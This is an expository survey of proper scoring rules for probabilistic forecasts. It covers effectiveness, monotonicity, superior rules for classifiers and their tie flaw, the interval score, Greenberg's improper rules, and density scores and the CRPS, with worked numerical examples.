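Friedman (1983), in *Effective Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts*, studied effectiveness. A scoring rule is effective with respect to a chosen distance if the expected score falls as the distance between the report and the true distribution grows, so the closer of any two reports has the higher expected score.

Friedman proved that the quadratic and spherical rules are effective for suitable distances. The quadratic rule uses ordinary straight-line distance, because the expected loss from misreporting is the square of that distance. For the spherical rule, we draw an arrow from the origin to each list of probabilities and rescale it to length 1. The distance between two forecasts is the length of the chord between the tips of their arrows. A forecaster who misreports has an expected score equal to the one she would get by reporting honestly, multiplied by the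 cosine of the angle between the arrows for her belief and her report, so a wider angle means both a longer chord and a lower expected score.

This explains the spherical column in the table for a belief of 70%. The arrow for 70% is 10.5° from the arrow for 60% and 9.2° from the arrow for 80%, so 80% is closer by the chord distance.

The logarithmic rule is not effective. According to Bickel, Friedman only conjectured that no distance would work. In *Should Scoring Rules be “Effective”?* (1985), Nau showed that the rule violates a transitivity condition that every effective rule must satisfy. An example with three forecasters shows how this can happen:

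| Forecaster | Sunny | Cloudy | Rainy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Ben | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Cal | 10% | 60% | 30% |

Suppose each of them has to submit one of the other two forecasts under the logarithmic rule. Ann expects −1.46 points from Ben's forecast and −1.66 from Cal's, so if the rule were effective, her forecast would be closer to Ben's than to Cal's. Likewise, Cal expects a higher score from Ann's forecast than from Ben's, and Ben expects a higher score from Cal's than from Ann's. The distance between Ann and Ben would then have to be less than the distance between Ann and Cal, which would be less than the distance between Cal and Ben, which would be less than the distance between Ben and Ann. No distance can satisfy this, because the chain begins and ends with the same pair. Under the quadratic and spherical rules, each forecaster expects the same score from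 either of the other two forecasts, so this contradiction doesn't arise.

### Should a rule be effective?

The case for effectiveness concerns forecasters who can't report their beliefs exactly. A client who wants a probability for every possible exchange rate next month may ask a forecaster to choose the centre and width of a bell curve. If her belief is lopsided, no bell curve matches it. Under strict propriety, her exact belief would be her best report, but this doesn't determine which bell curve she will choose instead. Supporters of effectiveness wanted her choice to stay close to her belief, and described this as a kind of monotonicity.

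Nau replied that effectiveness adds transitivity rather than monotonicity to strict propriety, and that transitivity is hard to justify as a requirement on behaviour. The example of Ann, Ben and Cal supports him, because each of them can rank the available forecasts consistently. The conflict appears only when we compare the rankings of three people with different beliefs, and nobody has to act on all three rankings.

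Effectiveness is also a weaker guarantee than it seems, because "close" means close by whatever distance suits the rule. Under the spherical rule, for example, 80% is closer to 70% than 60% is. For some natural distances, no rule is effective. Nau showed that one such distance is the sum of the absolute differences between two forecasts' probabilities. This problem arises only with three or more outcomes, because for yes/no questions that sum is twice the difference between the two reports, and the quadratic rule is effective for it.

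Waghmare and Ziegel explain that, for smooth rules, the expected loss from a small misreport behaves like a squared distance. With three outcomes, small misreports with the same expected loss therefore form an ellipse around the belief. Reports with the same sum of absolute differences from the belief form a hexagon, so expected loss and the sum of absolute differences can't rank all reports the same way.

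A client could ask for a stricter condition, that a forecaster who believes p and reports r should lose exactly as much expected score as one who believes r and reports p. Bickel cites a 1998 proof by the economist Reinhard Selten that only the quadratic rule meets this condition, which Selten called neutrality. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a wider family of rules with symmetric losses, called kernel scores, and show that the square root of the loss is then a true distance. For instance, with three kinds of weather, counting the squared error for rain twice keeps the loss symmetric, but the rule no longer treats all outcomes alike. Among rules that do treat them alike, only the quadratic rule has symmetric losses. The spherical rule's losses are not symmetric, so a rule can be effective without meeting this condition.

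### Reporting a summary instead of a distribution

Forecasters often report a single number, such as the mean, or average, temperature they expect, or the median, which they think the outcome is equally likely to be above or below. The median is one kind of quantile, a value that the outcome stays below with a chosen probability. For single-number forecasts, the counterpart of propriety is consistency, which requires that no other report have a better expected score, given the forecaster's beliefs, than the true summary of those beliefs.

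For forecasts of a single number, a strictly consistent score is usually also order-sensitive. Suppose a forecaster's belief has a mean of 20 degrees and she considers reporting 30. If we start with a distribution whose mean is 30 and gradually mix in her belief, the mean moves continuously from 30 to 20. By the argument for mixtures, her expected score from reporting that mean rises along the way. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* reaches the same conclusion for means and quantiles by building their scores from thresholds.

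The argument fails for summaries that jump. Suppose the number of rainy days next weekend is 0 with probability 50%, 1 with 10% and 2 with 40%. If a forecaster has to name the most likely number and earns a point for being right, her best report is 0. But she expects 0.4 points from reporting 2 and only 0.1 from reporting 1, even though 1 is closer to 0. Fissler and Ziegel give the most likely value, or mode, as an example of a summary with strictly consistent scores that are not order-sensitive.

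When a forecaster reports several summaries at once, prediction-monotonicity can fail even if none of the summaries jumps. In 2008 Lambert and colleagues proposed that a forecaster who improves one summary without making the others worse should have a higher expected score. They found that this is possible only if each summary has a strictly consistent score of its own, and that the total score must then be a sum of separate scores. Fissler and Ziegel prove the first result under weaker assumptions, and the second for many common summaries.

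This excludes the mean reported together with the variance (the average squared distance from the mean), because the variance has no strictly consistent score of its own. If one person is certain that the temperature will be 0 degrees and another is certain that it will be 10, both have a variance of zero, so such a score would have to make zero the best report for each. Someone who gives each temperature a 50% chance has a variance of 25, but zero would be her best report too, because her expected score for any report is the average of theirs.

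We can still score the pair honestly. The mean and variance together determine the average of the squared temperature, so we can apply squared error to the mean and to that average. Suppose the true mean is 2 and the true variance is 1, which makes the average square 5:

| Reported mean | Reported variance | Implied average square | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
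| 2 | 4 | 8 | 9 |

Suppose a forecaster reports a mean of 1 and a variance of 4. If she then corrects the mean but not the variance, her loss rises from 1 to 9, because her errors in the mean and the variance had cancelled out in the average square.

Even moving the mean and the variance straight towards the truth doesn't always improve the score. A mean of −0.5 with a variance of 3.5 loses 7.81, while a mean of 0 with a variance of 3, which is closer to the truth on the same straight line, loses 8. Fissler and Ziegel prove that, under mild conditions, there is always some path to the truth along which the expected score keeps improving. This path may be curved, but it is straight when the forecast consists of several means.

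The counterpart of effectiveness requires the expected score to depend only on how far the reported numbers are from the true ones. Savage had already shown that squared error is essentially the only such score for a mean. For several means, Fissler and Ziegel find that the squared errors must also be weighted equally and that distance must be measured in a straight line.

For quantiles, they prove that no reasonably smooth score is prediction-monotone across a broad range of distributions. Suppose tomorrow's rainfall is equally likely to be 4, 5 or 20 millimetres, so the median is 5. If a forecaster loses a point for each millimetre of error, a report of 3 loses 6.67 points on average and a report of 7 loses only 6, although both are 2 millimetres from the median. If every distribution under consideration is symmetric around its median, two reports equally far from the median lose the same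 number of points on average.

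## Monotonicity with three or more outcomes

On a yes/no question, a forecaster can raise one probability only by lowering the other, and every proper rule is prediction-monotonic. With three outcomes, a proper rule can give the higher score to the forecaster who put less probability on what happened. Suppose two forecasters give probabilities for outcomes A, B and C, and A happens:

| Forecast for A, B, C | Quadratic | Spherical | Logarithmic |
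|---|---|---|---|
| Even: 40%, 30%, 30% | 0.460 | 0.686 | −0.916 |
| Bold: 45%, 55%, 0% | 0.395 | 0.633 | −0.799 |

The quadratic score here is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors on all three outcomes. That sum is 0.54 for the even forecast and 0.605 for the bold one. The spherical score is the probability of A divided by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. Both rules score the even forecast higher, although it gave A less probability. The logarithmic rule scores the bold forecast higher. According to Machete, Bickel found that the three rules also disagreed when he used them to rank competing forecasts empirically.

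Multiplying out the squares shows where the reversal comes from. If A happens, the quadratic score of a report r is

2r_A − (r_A² + r_B² + r_C²).

The part in brackets is a penalty for concentrating probability, and it is the same whichever outcome occurs. Without it, the rule would reward exaggeration, as the linear rule does. In the example, the bold forecaster gains 0.10 from her extra five percentage points on A, but her penalty is 0.505 instead of 0.34, mostly because she put 55% on B.

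For a given probability on the true outcome, the quadratic score is therefore highest when the forecaster spreads the rest evenly, as *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) points out. If A happens, any forecast that gives A more than 36.5% and splits the rest equally scores higher than the bold forecast. With a hundred possible outcomes, 23% on A would be enough.

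As in the yes/no proof, we can compare a forecaster who believes p with one who believes r. If Dᵢ is the number of points gained on outcome i by reporting p instead of r, the comparison gives Σᵢ (pᵢ−rᵢ)Dᵢ ≥ 0. Individual terms can be negative as long as the sum is not. Going from the even forecast to the bold one changes the three probabilities by 0.05, 0.25 and −0.30, and the three quadratic scores by −0.065, 0.335 and −0.765. The products add up to 0.31, so the quadratic rule satisfies the inequality even though the term for A is negative.

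"Better forecasts earn better scores" can therefore mean several things when there are more than two outcomes:

- *Straight-line monotonicity*: the score rises when the whole forecast moves straight towards certainty about what happened.
- *Full monotonicity*: the score rises whenever the probability of what happened rises, however the other probabilities change.
- *Superiority*: a forecast whose top choice was right always beats a forecast whose top choice was wrong.

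### Moving straight towards the outcome

Every proper rule is straight-line monotonic, apart from possible ties. To move a forecast straight towards A, the forecaster cuts every other probability by the same proportion and adds the freed probability to A. As we have seen, moving a report straight towards a belief never lowers the score that someone with that belief expects. Someone who is certain of A expects the score that the report gets when A happens, so that score can't fall, and it rises if the rule is strictly proper.

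If the even forecaster moves to 45% on A in this way, she puts 27.5% on each of the others. Her quadratic score rises from 0.460 to 0.546 and her spherical score from 0.686 to 0.757. The bold forecast doesn't lie on this line, so the result doesn't apply to it.

One might also want a forecaster's score to rise whenever she raises the probability of the actual outcome without raising any other. The quadratic, spherical and logarithmic rules all satisfy this condition, but propriety doesn't guarantee it. Suppose tomorrow will be one degree cooler than today, the same, or one degree warmer, and a proper rule gives minus the squared error of the forecast's mean. If the temperature stays the same, a forecast of 20%, 60% and 20% has a mean change of zero and scores 0. Moving the 20% on "cooler" to "the same" gives 0%, 80% and 20%, which has a mean change of 0.2 and scores −0.04, so the rule violates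 the condition. Adding a tenth of the quadratic score makes the rule strictly proper, but the same move still lowers her score by 0.024.

### When only the outcome's probability counts

Full monotonicity is a much stronger requirement. Together with continuity, it implies that the scoring rule is local, meaning that the score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred.

Suppose two forecasts both give A 40%. The first gives B and C 30% each, and the second gives B 60% and C nothing. Suppose also that A happens. If we raise A in the second forecast by any amount, however small, full monotonicity requires it to beat the first. So if the score is continuous, the second forecast at exactly 40% can't score below the first. The same argument with the forecasts swapped shows that the first can't score below the second, so they tie.

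With three or more outcomes, the logarithmic rule is the only local rule that is strictly proper, apart from a positive multiplier and a constant for each outcome. *Distinguishability and Accessible Information in Quantum Theory* presents a proof by the mathematician János Aczél, and its main idea is short. Suppose the score is F_A(r_A) when A happens and F_B(r_B) when B happens. Hold C's probability fixed and let t be the probability left for A and B together. A forecaster who gives A a probability of p, and reports q instead, can affect only this part of her expected score:

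pF_A(q) + (t−p)F_B(t−q).

For honesty to be best, the slope of this expression must be zero at q = p. Writing u for t−p, her probability for B, we get

pF_A′(p) = uF_B′(u).

The left side depends only on A's probability, p, and the right side only on B's, u. We can change u while holding p fixed, because C's probability can adjust to keep the total at 1, so both sides must equal a constant a. The score's slope at p is therefore a/p, which makes the score a ln p plus a constant, and strict propriety requires a to be positive.

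This step fails on yes/no questions because u is always 1−p and can't vary separately. Every yes/no rule is local, since one probability determines the other. The quadratic rule satisfies the equation, with both sides equal to 2p(1−p).

The sketch assumes that the scores are differentiable, but Aczél's proof derives this from propriety. Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry (2011), in *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces*, state the theorem for finite scores and forecasts that give every outcome a positive probability. Full monotonicity then requires a score of minus infinity at a probability of zero, because that score must be lower than the logarithmic score at every positive probability, and those scores have no lower bound. Any continuous, strictly proper rule with full monotonicity therefore has the logarithmic rule's unlimited losses.

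*Proper Scoring and Sufficiency* (2015) derives the logarithmic rule from a different requirement, that the expected loss from a misreport shouldn't change when we describe the outcomes differently without adding or removing relevant information. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70% and reports 50%. Under the quadratic rule, summed over both outcomes, she expects to lose 0.08. If we also toss a fair coin and count "rain and heads" and "rain and tails" as separate outcomes, her belief becomes 35%, 35% and 30%, and her report becomes 25%, 25% and 50%. Her expected loss falls to 0.06, although the coin has nothing to do with the weather. Under the logarithmic rule, the expected loss is 0.082 in both cases.

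A related property of the logarithmic rule is that grouping questions together or splitting them up doesn't change a forecaster's total score. As Greenberg notes, a forecaster who gives 60% and 50% to two independent events that both happen gets the same total as one who gives 30% to the pair, because ln 0.6 + ln 0.5 = ln 0.3.

Dawid and colleagues also study a looser kind of locality, in which the score may depend on the probabilities of the outcome and its neighbours. Some of these rules use only the ratios between neighbouring probabilities, which helps when the probabilities themselves are hard to calculate. Their example is estimating the number of fish in a lake by repeatedly catching a fish, tagging it and throwing it back. The usual estimate is complicated because nobody can count the fish never caught. A rule that leaves out the outcome "never caught" gives a simple formula. If 100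 catches produce 80 different fish, 65 of them caught only once, the estimated number of catches per fish is (100−65)/80, or 0.44, which implies about 229 fish. Rules that use only these ratios are not fully monotonic, because doubling the probabilities of the outcome and all its neighbours leaves the score unchanged.

### Rewarding the right top choice

People who build classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, often care most about whether the program's top choice is right. Ahmadian, Ghatee and Wahlström (2024), in *Superior Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Evaluation of Single-Label Multi-Class Classification Tasks*, object that the usual rules can give a forecast with the wrong top choice a better score than one with the right top choice. In their example, one forecast gives the true category 34% and each of two others 33%. A second forecast gives the true category 49%, a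 false one 51% and the third nothing. The second forecast's top choice is wrong, but it scores higher under both the quadratic rule (0.48 against 0.35) and the logarithmic rule. They argue that a forecast with the right top choice should always score higher than one with the wrong top choice, and they call a rule with this property superior.

Ahmadian and colleagues fix this by deducting points whenever the top choice is wrong. With m categories, the quadratic score for a right choice can fall to about 1/m, when the forecast barely favours the true category over all the others. This is (m−1)/m less than a perfect forecast scores, so they deduct (m−1)/m for a wrong choice. For the logarithmic rule they deduct ln m. In their example with three categories, the deduction lowers the wrong forecast's score from 0.48 to −0.19, below that of the correct one.

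*Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) shows that much smaller deductions are enough. Under the quadratic rule, a wrong choice scores at best close to ½, when the forecast gives the true outcome just under 50% and one other outcome just over 50%. The deduction only has to close the gap between ½ and 1/m. The corresponding gap for the logarithmic rule is ln(m/2).

| Categories | Quadratic: smallest | Quadratic: published | Logarithmic: smallest | Logarithmic: published |
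|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.405 | 1.099 |
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.900 | 1.609 | 2.303 |
| 20 | 0.450 | 0.950 | 2.303 | 2.996 |

With two categories, the gap is zero because the quadratic and logarithmic rules already give a better score to any report that puts the true category above 50% than to any report that puts it below 50%.

Deducting points for a wrong top choice is a form of zero-one scoring, so adding a deduction of any size to a strictly proper rule keeps the total strictly proper, provided the rule handles ties correctly. The original proof reached this conclusion by wrongly assuming that honest forecasters never incur the deduction. As Ahmadian points out, they incur it whenever something other than their top choice happens. For example, a forecaster who honestly reports 50%, 30% and 20% loses ⅔ of a point half the time, or 0.33 on average.

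### What happens to ties

Suppose a rule counts a tie as right whenever the true outcome is among the tied top choices. A forecaster believes that the probabilities of A, B and C are 51%, 49% and 0%. If she reports this under the quadratic rule with a deduction of ⅔, she expects 0.500 points before the deduction and loses ⅔ with probability 0.49, which leaves 0.174. If she slightly misreports her beliefs as 50%, 50% and 0%, her expected quadratic score falls by only 0.0002 but she avoids the deduction, so she gains about 0.33 points in expectation.

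Larger misreports can also improve a forecaster's expected score. A forecaster who believes 50%, 30% and 20% can report one third for each and be counted as right whatever happens, because all three outcomes tie for the highest probability. The code that Ahmadian and colleagues released resolves ties this way. Reporting equal probabilities improves this forecaster's expected score under any deduction above 0.093, which is well below the smallest deduction that makes the rule superior. In Ahmadian's test with 13 categories and the published deduction, equal probabilities scored better than honest reports for 2,999 of 3,000 randomly drawn beliefs.

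Counting every tie as wrong creates the opposite problem. A forecaster who really believes 50%, 50% and 0% then suffers the deduction for certain, and she can avoid it half the time by reporting 50.1% and 49.9%. This pays for a deduction of any size. Two other treatments work. The rule can break ties by a fixed order, such as alphabetical order, or it can share the credit among the tied outcomes, as Gneiting and Raftery do in their version of zero-one scoring. These are the expected scores for the forecaster who believes 51%, 49% and 0%:

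| How the rule treats a tie | Honest report | Report of 50%, 50%, 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Right if the truth is among the tied outcomes | 0.1735 | 0.5000 |
| Always wrong | 0.1735 | −0.1667 |
| Goes to A, the first in alphabetical order | 0.1735 | 0.1733 |
| Credit shared equally | 0.1735 | 0.1667 |

Ahmadian notes that programs that give forecasts to many decimal places almost never produce an exact tie, so the flaw shouldn't have affected the published experiments. But people who give round numbers often produce ties, so a tournament organiser who adopted the first treatment would soon see many of them.

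### Do superior rules choose better classifiers?

Ahmadian and colleagues tested their rules on nine datasets with 3 to 13 categories, mostly from sensors. One task was to identify a driver from the car's movements, and another was to identify which of 12 monitoring sites had recorded a set of air-pollution readings. They trained a neural network on each dataset and used a scoring rule to decide either which saved version to keep or when to stop training. They judged the chosen version by its F1 score, which combines how often the network is right when it predicts a category with how many of that category's cases it finds.

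The versions chosen using a score with a deduction had higher F1 scores in all 36 comparisons. The average gain was 3.0 percentage points for the quadratic rule and 1.8 for the logarithmic rule, and individual gains ranged from 0.03 to 8.6. The scores with a deduction also tracked F1 more closely during training. On the air-pollution data, the quadratic score's correlation with F1 rose from 0.68 to 0.90 when the score was used to decide when to stop training.

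F1 depends only on the program's top choices, and the deduction adds weight to those choices, so these results are less surprising than they look. The deduction may also have been far larger than intended. According to Ahmadian, the released code averaged the squared errors over the categories without shrinking the deduction to match. With 13 categories, this made the deduction equivalent to 12 points instead of 0.92, so the score depended almost entirely on the number of errors. The pseudocode in the 2024 paper does shrink the deduction.

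Ahmadian's later experiment varied the deduction while keeping the trained networks the same. It used handwritten digits and small photographs, each with ten categories, and made some of the tasks harder with less training data, wrong labels or both. These are the averages over the four settings where the networks made enough mistakes for the deduction to matter:

| Deduction, quadratic rule | F1 score | Calibration error |
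|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 0.194 |
| Just above the smallest superior one (0.4) | 64.0% | 0.208 |
| Published (0.9) | 64.8% | 0.225 |
| Very large (50) | 65.3% | 0.248 |

The average F1 score keeps rising after the deduction is large enough to make the rule superior, and calibration gets worse at every step. F1 should have levelled off at that point if putting right choices ahead of wrong ones were what helped. But the evidence is thin. Over all eight settings planned in advance, the published deduction beat the smallest one by 0.4 points on average (95% interval −0.2 to 0.9). In an added test on handwritten characters with 47 categories, larger deductions didn't raise F1 at all.

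Ahmadian had also planned a comparison with a blend of squared error and error rate, which was meant to give errors extra weight without being superior. The blend turned out to be a rescaled version of the penalised rule, and it was superior at every weight tested except zero. So the experiment can't separate the effect of superiority from the effect of counting errors more heavily. Choosing networks by error rate alone did as well as choosing them by the penalised rule with the largest deduction. Someone who cares only about top choices may as well use the error rate, and report a strictly proper score separately for the quality of the probabilities.

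### Why no rule can have both

Full monotonicity and superiority contradict each other whenever there are at least three outcomes. Suppose A happens after these two forecasts:

| Forecast for A, B, C | Quadratic | Logarithmic | Quadratic with deduction of ⅔ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49%, 51%, 0% | 0.480 | −0.713 | −0.187 |
| 34%, 33%, 33% | 0.347 | −1.079 | 0.347 |

Full monotonicity requires the top forecast to score better because it gave A more probability, while superiority requires the bottom one to score better because it rated A the most likely outcome. No scoring rule can satisfy both requirements, whether or not it is proper or smooth. This conflict can't arise on a yes/no question, because a forecast that gives the actual outcome more than 50% always gives it more probability than one that gives it less than 50%.

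The bottom forecast does not seem better in general. The forecaster almost said she had no idea, and a slight change in her numbers would have made her top choice wrong. She does deserve the higher score if somebody had to act on her top choice and nothing else about the forecast mattered. But a bookmaker setting odds would have done better with the forecast that gave A 49%.

### Should the other probabilities count?

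In *Scoring in Context*, Douven describes three colleagues who forecast an election with three candidates. All of them give Charlotte, who wins, a 40% chance. David gives the two losers 10% and 50%, Emma gives them 50% and 10%, and Frank gives them 30% each. The logarithmic rule scores all three forecasts −0.92. The quadratic rule gives Frank 0.46 and the others 0.38.

Supporters of the logarithmic rule see no reason to prefer Frank, because all three forecasters gave the winner, Charlotte, the same probability. The statistician José Bernardo argued, in a passage that Gneiting and Raftery quote, that we should judge a scientist's conclusions only by the probability placed close to the true value. Bickel finds it a compelling advantage of the logarithmic rule that putting more probability on the true outcome always improves the score. The opening example supports him, because the quadratic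 rule ranked the bold forecaster behind her rival even though she gave A more probability and may have known that C was impossible.

A defender of the quadratic rule can answer that the bold forecaster was also more confident in an outcome that didn't happen, and that the reversal concerns only a single outcome. If her probabilities of 45%, 55% and 0% were correct, she would average 0.505 points, while the even forecast would average 0.35. She scores slightly lower than the even forecast when A happens, but much higher when B happens. Over many questions, the probabilities on outcomes that didn't happen add noise to the comparison but don't bias it against honest experts.

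The economist Reinhard Selten preferred the quadratic rule for another reason. According to Douven, he thought the logarithmic rule too sensitive to small differences between probabilities in some cases and not sensitive enough in others. For instance, lowering the probability of the true outcome from 1% to 0.1% worsens the logarithmic score by 2.3 points, as much as lowering it from 100% to 10%.

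The case for counting the other probabilities is strongest when some wrong answers are nearer to the truth than others. Douven keeps the same numbers but replaces the candidates with exam grades. David gives an A 10%, a B 50% and a C 40%, while Emma gives an A 50%, a B 10% and a C 40%. The student gets a C. David now seems closer to the truth, because he put more on the neighbouring grade, but the quadratic and logarithmic rules both give him the same score as Emma. *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers* (2023) criticises both rules for the same reason, since their scores stay the same if we reorder the categories.

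Douven's own remedy is to weight each squared error by that grade's distance from the true one. This makes the rule improper. With the weights in his example, David expects a penalty of 0.123 if he reports honestly and 0.118 if he reports 14.6%, 54.8% and 30.6%. Douven proves that every rule of this kind is improper if its weights grow with distance. He thinks the mainstream is too quick to reject improper rules, since a rule that can't elicit honest reports may still be useful for other purposes.

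But a rule can reward closeness and still be proper. The ranked probability score, which Epstein introduced in 1969, is strictly proper. It adds up the squared errors on the cumulative questions "Is the grade an A?" and "Is it a B or better?" After a C, David's answers of 10% and 60% have a total squared error of 0.37. Frank's total is 0.45 and Emma's is 0.61, so David comes first.

This score isn't fully monotonic either, but here that seems reasonable. A forecaster who gave a B 65% and a C 35% would have a total squared error of 0.42 and would beat Frank, even though Frank gave the true grade, C, 40%. But Frank also gave 30% to an A, which is two grades away from the true one. This reason for preferring the 35% forecast doesn't apply when the categories have no order, as with election candidates.

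## Forecasts of numbers: intervals and distributions

Exam grades take only a few ordered values, but many forecasts concern a number that could fall anywhere on a scale, such as tomorrow's temperature or the year a bridge opened. A forecaster can state her belief about such a number as an interval, which takes only two numbers, or as a whole probability distribution.

### The interval score

Suppose a quiz asks for a 90% interval for the year a bridge opened. The forecaster should report a first year L and a last year U such that she thinks there is a 5% chance the bridge opened before L and a 5% chance it opened after U. If the rule gave her a point whenever the interval contained the true year, she could get the point by reporting 0 to 3000, so the score also has to reward narrow intervals.

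Gneiting and Raftery recommend the interval score, which they trace back to work by Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972. For a 90% interval and a true value x, it is

- −(U−L) if x lies inside the interval
- −(U−L) − 20(L−x) if x lies below L
- −(U−L) − 20(x−U) if x lies above U.

For a 90% interval, the forecaster loses one point for each year of the interval's width, plus 20 points for each year by which the true value falls outside it. For an interval that should miss the true value with probability α, the penalty per year outside is 2/α points, so it is 4 points for a 50% interval.

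If she moves U one year later, she always loses one point for the extra width, but she saves 20 points if the truth lies beyond U. The move is worthwhile as long as she thinks the truth has more than a 1 in 20 chance of lying beyond U. She should stop at the year that she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding, which is the 95% quantile of her belief. The same reasoning puts L at the 5% quantile.

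If she thinks that any date from 1800 to 1900 is equally likely, her best report is 1805–1895:

| Reported interval | Charge for width | Expected charge for missing | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1810–1890 | 80 | 20 | −100 |
| 1805–1895 | 90 | 5 | −95 |
| 1801–1891 | 90 | 8.2 | −98.2 |
| 1800–1900 | 100 | 0 | −100 |

The interval 1801–1891 also has a 90% chance of containing the truth, but it scores worse because it leaves 1% below and 9% above.

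Gneiting and Raftery tested the score on 100,000 simulated forecasts of a series that is much harder to predict at some times than at others. They compared three ways to make a 95% interval. The first used the true quantiles given the series' current value, the second used long-run quantiles that ignored the current value, and the third minimized average width while keeping 95% coverage. All three contained the true value about 95% of the time, and the third was the narrowest on average, so coverage and average width alone would have wrongly ranked it first. It kept its average width low by shrinking to a single point whenever the uncertainty was greatest. Under the score, the third method lost about 11% more points than the first, and the second lost about 68% more.

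### Proper for two numbers

The interval score uses only two numbers from a forecaster's belief, which may contain much more detail. Another forecaster might think that the bridge almost certainly opened in the 1840s or the 1880s and still have 5% and 95% quantiles of 1805 and 1895. She would give the same report and get the same score as the forecaster who finds all dates equally likely.

As a rule for whole distributions, the interval score is therefore proper but not strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel note that this is typical of rules that first reduce a distribution to a summary. As a rule for the two quantiles, the score has a unique best report if the quantiles are unique. A forecaster who gives 5% to the year 1700 and spreads the rest over 1800 to 1900 has no unique 5% quantile, so any L from 1700 to 1800 gives her the same expected score.

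The score is continuous in L and U and its slope is bounded, but it has a kink where either end equals the true value. It is also prediction-monotonic in the simple sense that moving either end towards the true value always raises the score. For instance, if the true value is above U, each year added to U lowers the score by one point for the extra width and raises it by 20 for the smaller miss.

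We can also measure the distances on another scale. Gneiting and Raftery prove that the score stays proper if we replace L, U and x by s(L), s(U) and s(x), for any function s that never decreases. The insurance argument still works, because the price and the payout change in the same proportion. With logarithms, for example, the penalty is ln(U/L) for width, plus 20 ln(x/U) if x lies above the interval.

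### What users dislike about it

Greenberg considered the ordinary and logarithmic versions for his training app and found several drawbacks, one being that the ordinary version depends on units. A length that misses the interval by one metre misses it by 100 centimetres, so a question in centimetres can outweigh all the others in the total score. The logarithmic version avoids this because it uses only ratios, but it can't handle quantities that may be zero or negative. Greenberg suggests the ordinary version for questions of similar scale, such as dates in the twentieth century, and the logarithmic one for questions like the number of trees in the United States.

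Both versions also allow unlimited losses. A beginner can cancel out a good record with one very bad interval, and a beginner who admits ignorance by giving a very wide interval receives a very large penalty. Users were also confused when they lost points even though their interval contained the true value, and when scores for intervals with different confidence levels didn't compare as they expected.

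Finally, the score is the same wherever the truth falls inside the interval. Greenberg thinks users expect more points when it falls in the middle than when it falls at the edge. This expectation is natural, but giving an interval doesn't imply that its middle is the most likely value. Someone waiting for a bus that comes at random, on average every 10 minutes, should give a 90% interval of about 0.5 to 30 minutes for the wait. The middle is about 15 minutes, but she thinks the bus will probably come within 7.

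Unlimited losses are easier to fix without giving up propriety. For a positive quantity, a designer could use the scale s(x) = x/(x+100), which always lies between 0 and 1, so no forecast could lose more than 20 points. The designer would still have to measure width and misses on the same scale, which Greenberg finds too restrictive.

### Greenberg's Distance and Order-of-magnitude rules

Greenberg instead designed two rules that give positive points when the interval contains the truth and the most points when the truth is in the middle. For the Distance rule, let w be the width of the interval divided by 100, and let d be the distance from the truth to the nearest end, also divided by 100, when the truth lies outside. For a 90% interval, the score is

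- 40(U−x)(x−L)/[(U−L)²(1+w)] if the truth lies inside
- −20d − wd/(1+d) if the truth lies outside.

The score is 10/(1+w) when the truth is at the interval's midpoint, falls to zero at either end and becomes negative outside. The Order-of-magnitude rule uses the same formula but replaces the values with their logarithms and divides by ln 100 instead of 100.

Greenberg acknowledges that neither rule is proper. The forecaster who thinks all dates from 1800 to 1900 equally likely shows how far they depart from it:

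| Reported interval | Expected interval score | Expected score under the Distance rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1805–1895 | −95 | 3.11 |
| 1800–1900 | −100 | 3.33 |
| 1788–1912 | −124 | 3.50 |

Under the Distance rule, she scores better by including years she considers impossible. Widening the interval moves its ends away from the truth, which gains her more points than the small deduction for width takes away. The Order-of-magnitude rule has the same flaw. If someone thinks a town's population is between 1,000 and 100,000, with every value of its logarithm equally likely, her honest interval is about 1,260 to 79,400. Reporting 575 to 174,000 raises her expected score from 3.11 to 3.50, as in the table.

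The final versions in the app stretch each interval slightly, so that it still earns some points when the truth is right on its edge, and limit the loss on any question to about 57 points. Neither change restores propriety. With the stretched Distance rule, the honest report in the example has an expected score of 3.13, still well below 3.50. Greenberg accepted the lack of propriety in order to have a score that users find intuitive. But the app is meant to teach calibration, and a user who learned to maximise her points on questions like this one would give "90%" intervals that she was certain contained the truth.

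### Scoring a density

A forecaster who gave every quantile would have described her whole distribution. She could also describe it with a density, a curve for which the area under any stretch is the probability that the number falls in that range. If all dates from 1800 to 1900 are equally likely, the density is 0.01 per year throughout that century and zero elsewhere.

The logarithmic score of a density f is ln f(x), where x is the true value. It is strictly proper for distributions that have a density. If we measure time in centuries instead of years, every density becomes 100 times as high and every score rises by ln 100, so the differences between forecasters' scores stay the same.

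Unlike a probability, a density can be arbitrarily large, so this score has no upper limit. Forecasters can exploit this if the true values are sure to be round numbers. Someone who puts 1% of her probability in an interval a millionth of a degree wide around 20 gets a density of about 10,000 there. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem arose in a forecasting challenge in Southampton in 2005. The evaluator can avoid it by treating the round numbers as separate outcomes with probabilities of their own.

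Scoring the height of the density without taking its logarithm is improper for much the same reason as the linear rule. A forecaster gets her best expected score by concentrating her probability on the most likely value.

### The continuous ranked probability score

The ranked probability score for exam grades adds up squared errors on questions such as "Is it a B or better?" The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, does the same for every possible cutoff on a scale. Let F(t) be the probability that the forecaster gives to the true value being at most t. As t rises, F(t) climbs from 0 to 1. The outcome, once known, is a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the true value x. The CRPS is minus the squared gap between the curve and the step, added up over all t:

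CRPS = −∫ (F(t) − 1{t ≥ x})² dt,

where 1{t ≥ x} is 1 if t is at least x and 0 otherwise.

At each t, F(t) is a forecast for a yes/no question, and the squared gap is its quadratic penalty. Honest reporting minimizes the expected penalty on each question, so the CRPS is proper. It is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean. Some distributions have such heavy tails that even an honest report has an expected score of minus infinity, so other reports can tie with it.

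An equivalent formula is easier to compute. Let X and X′ be two independent draws from the forecast. Then

CRPS = ½ × average of |X−X′| − average of |X−x|.

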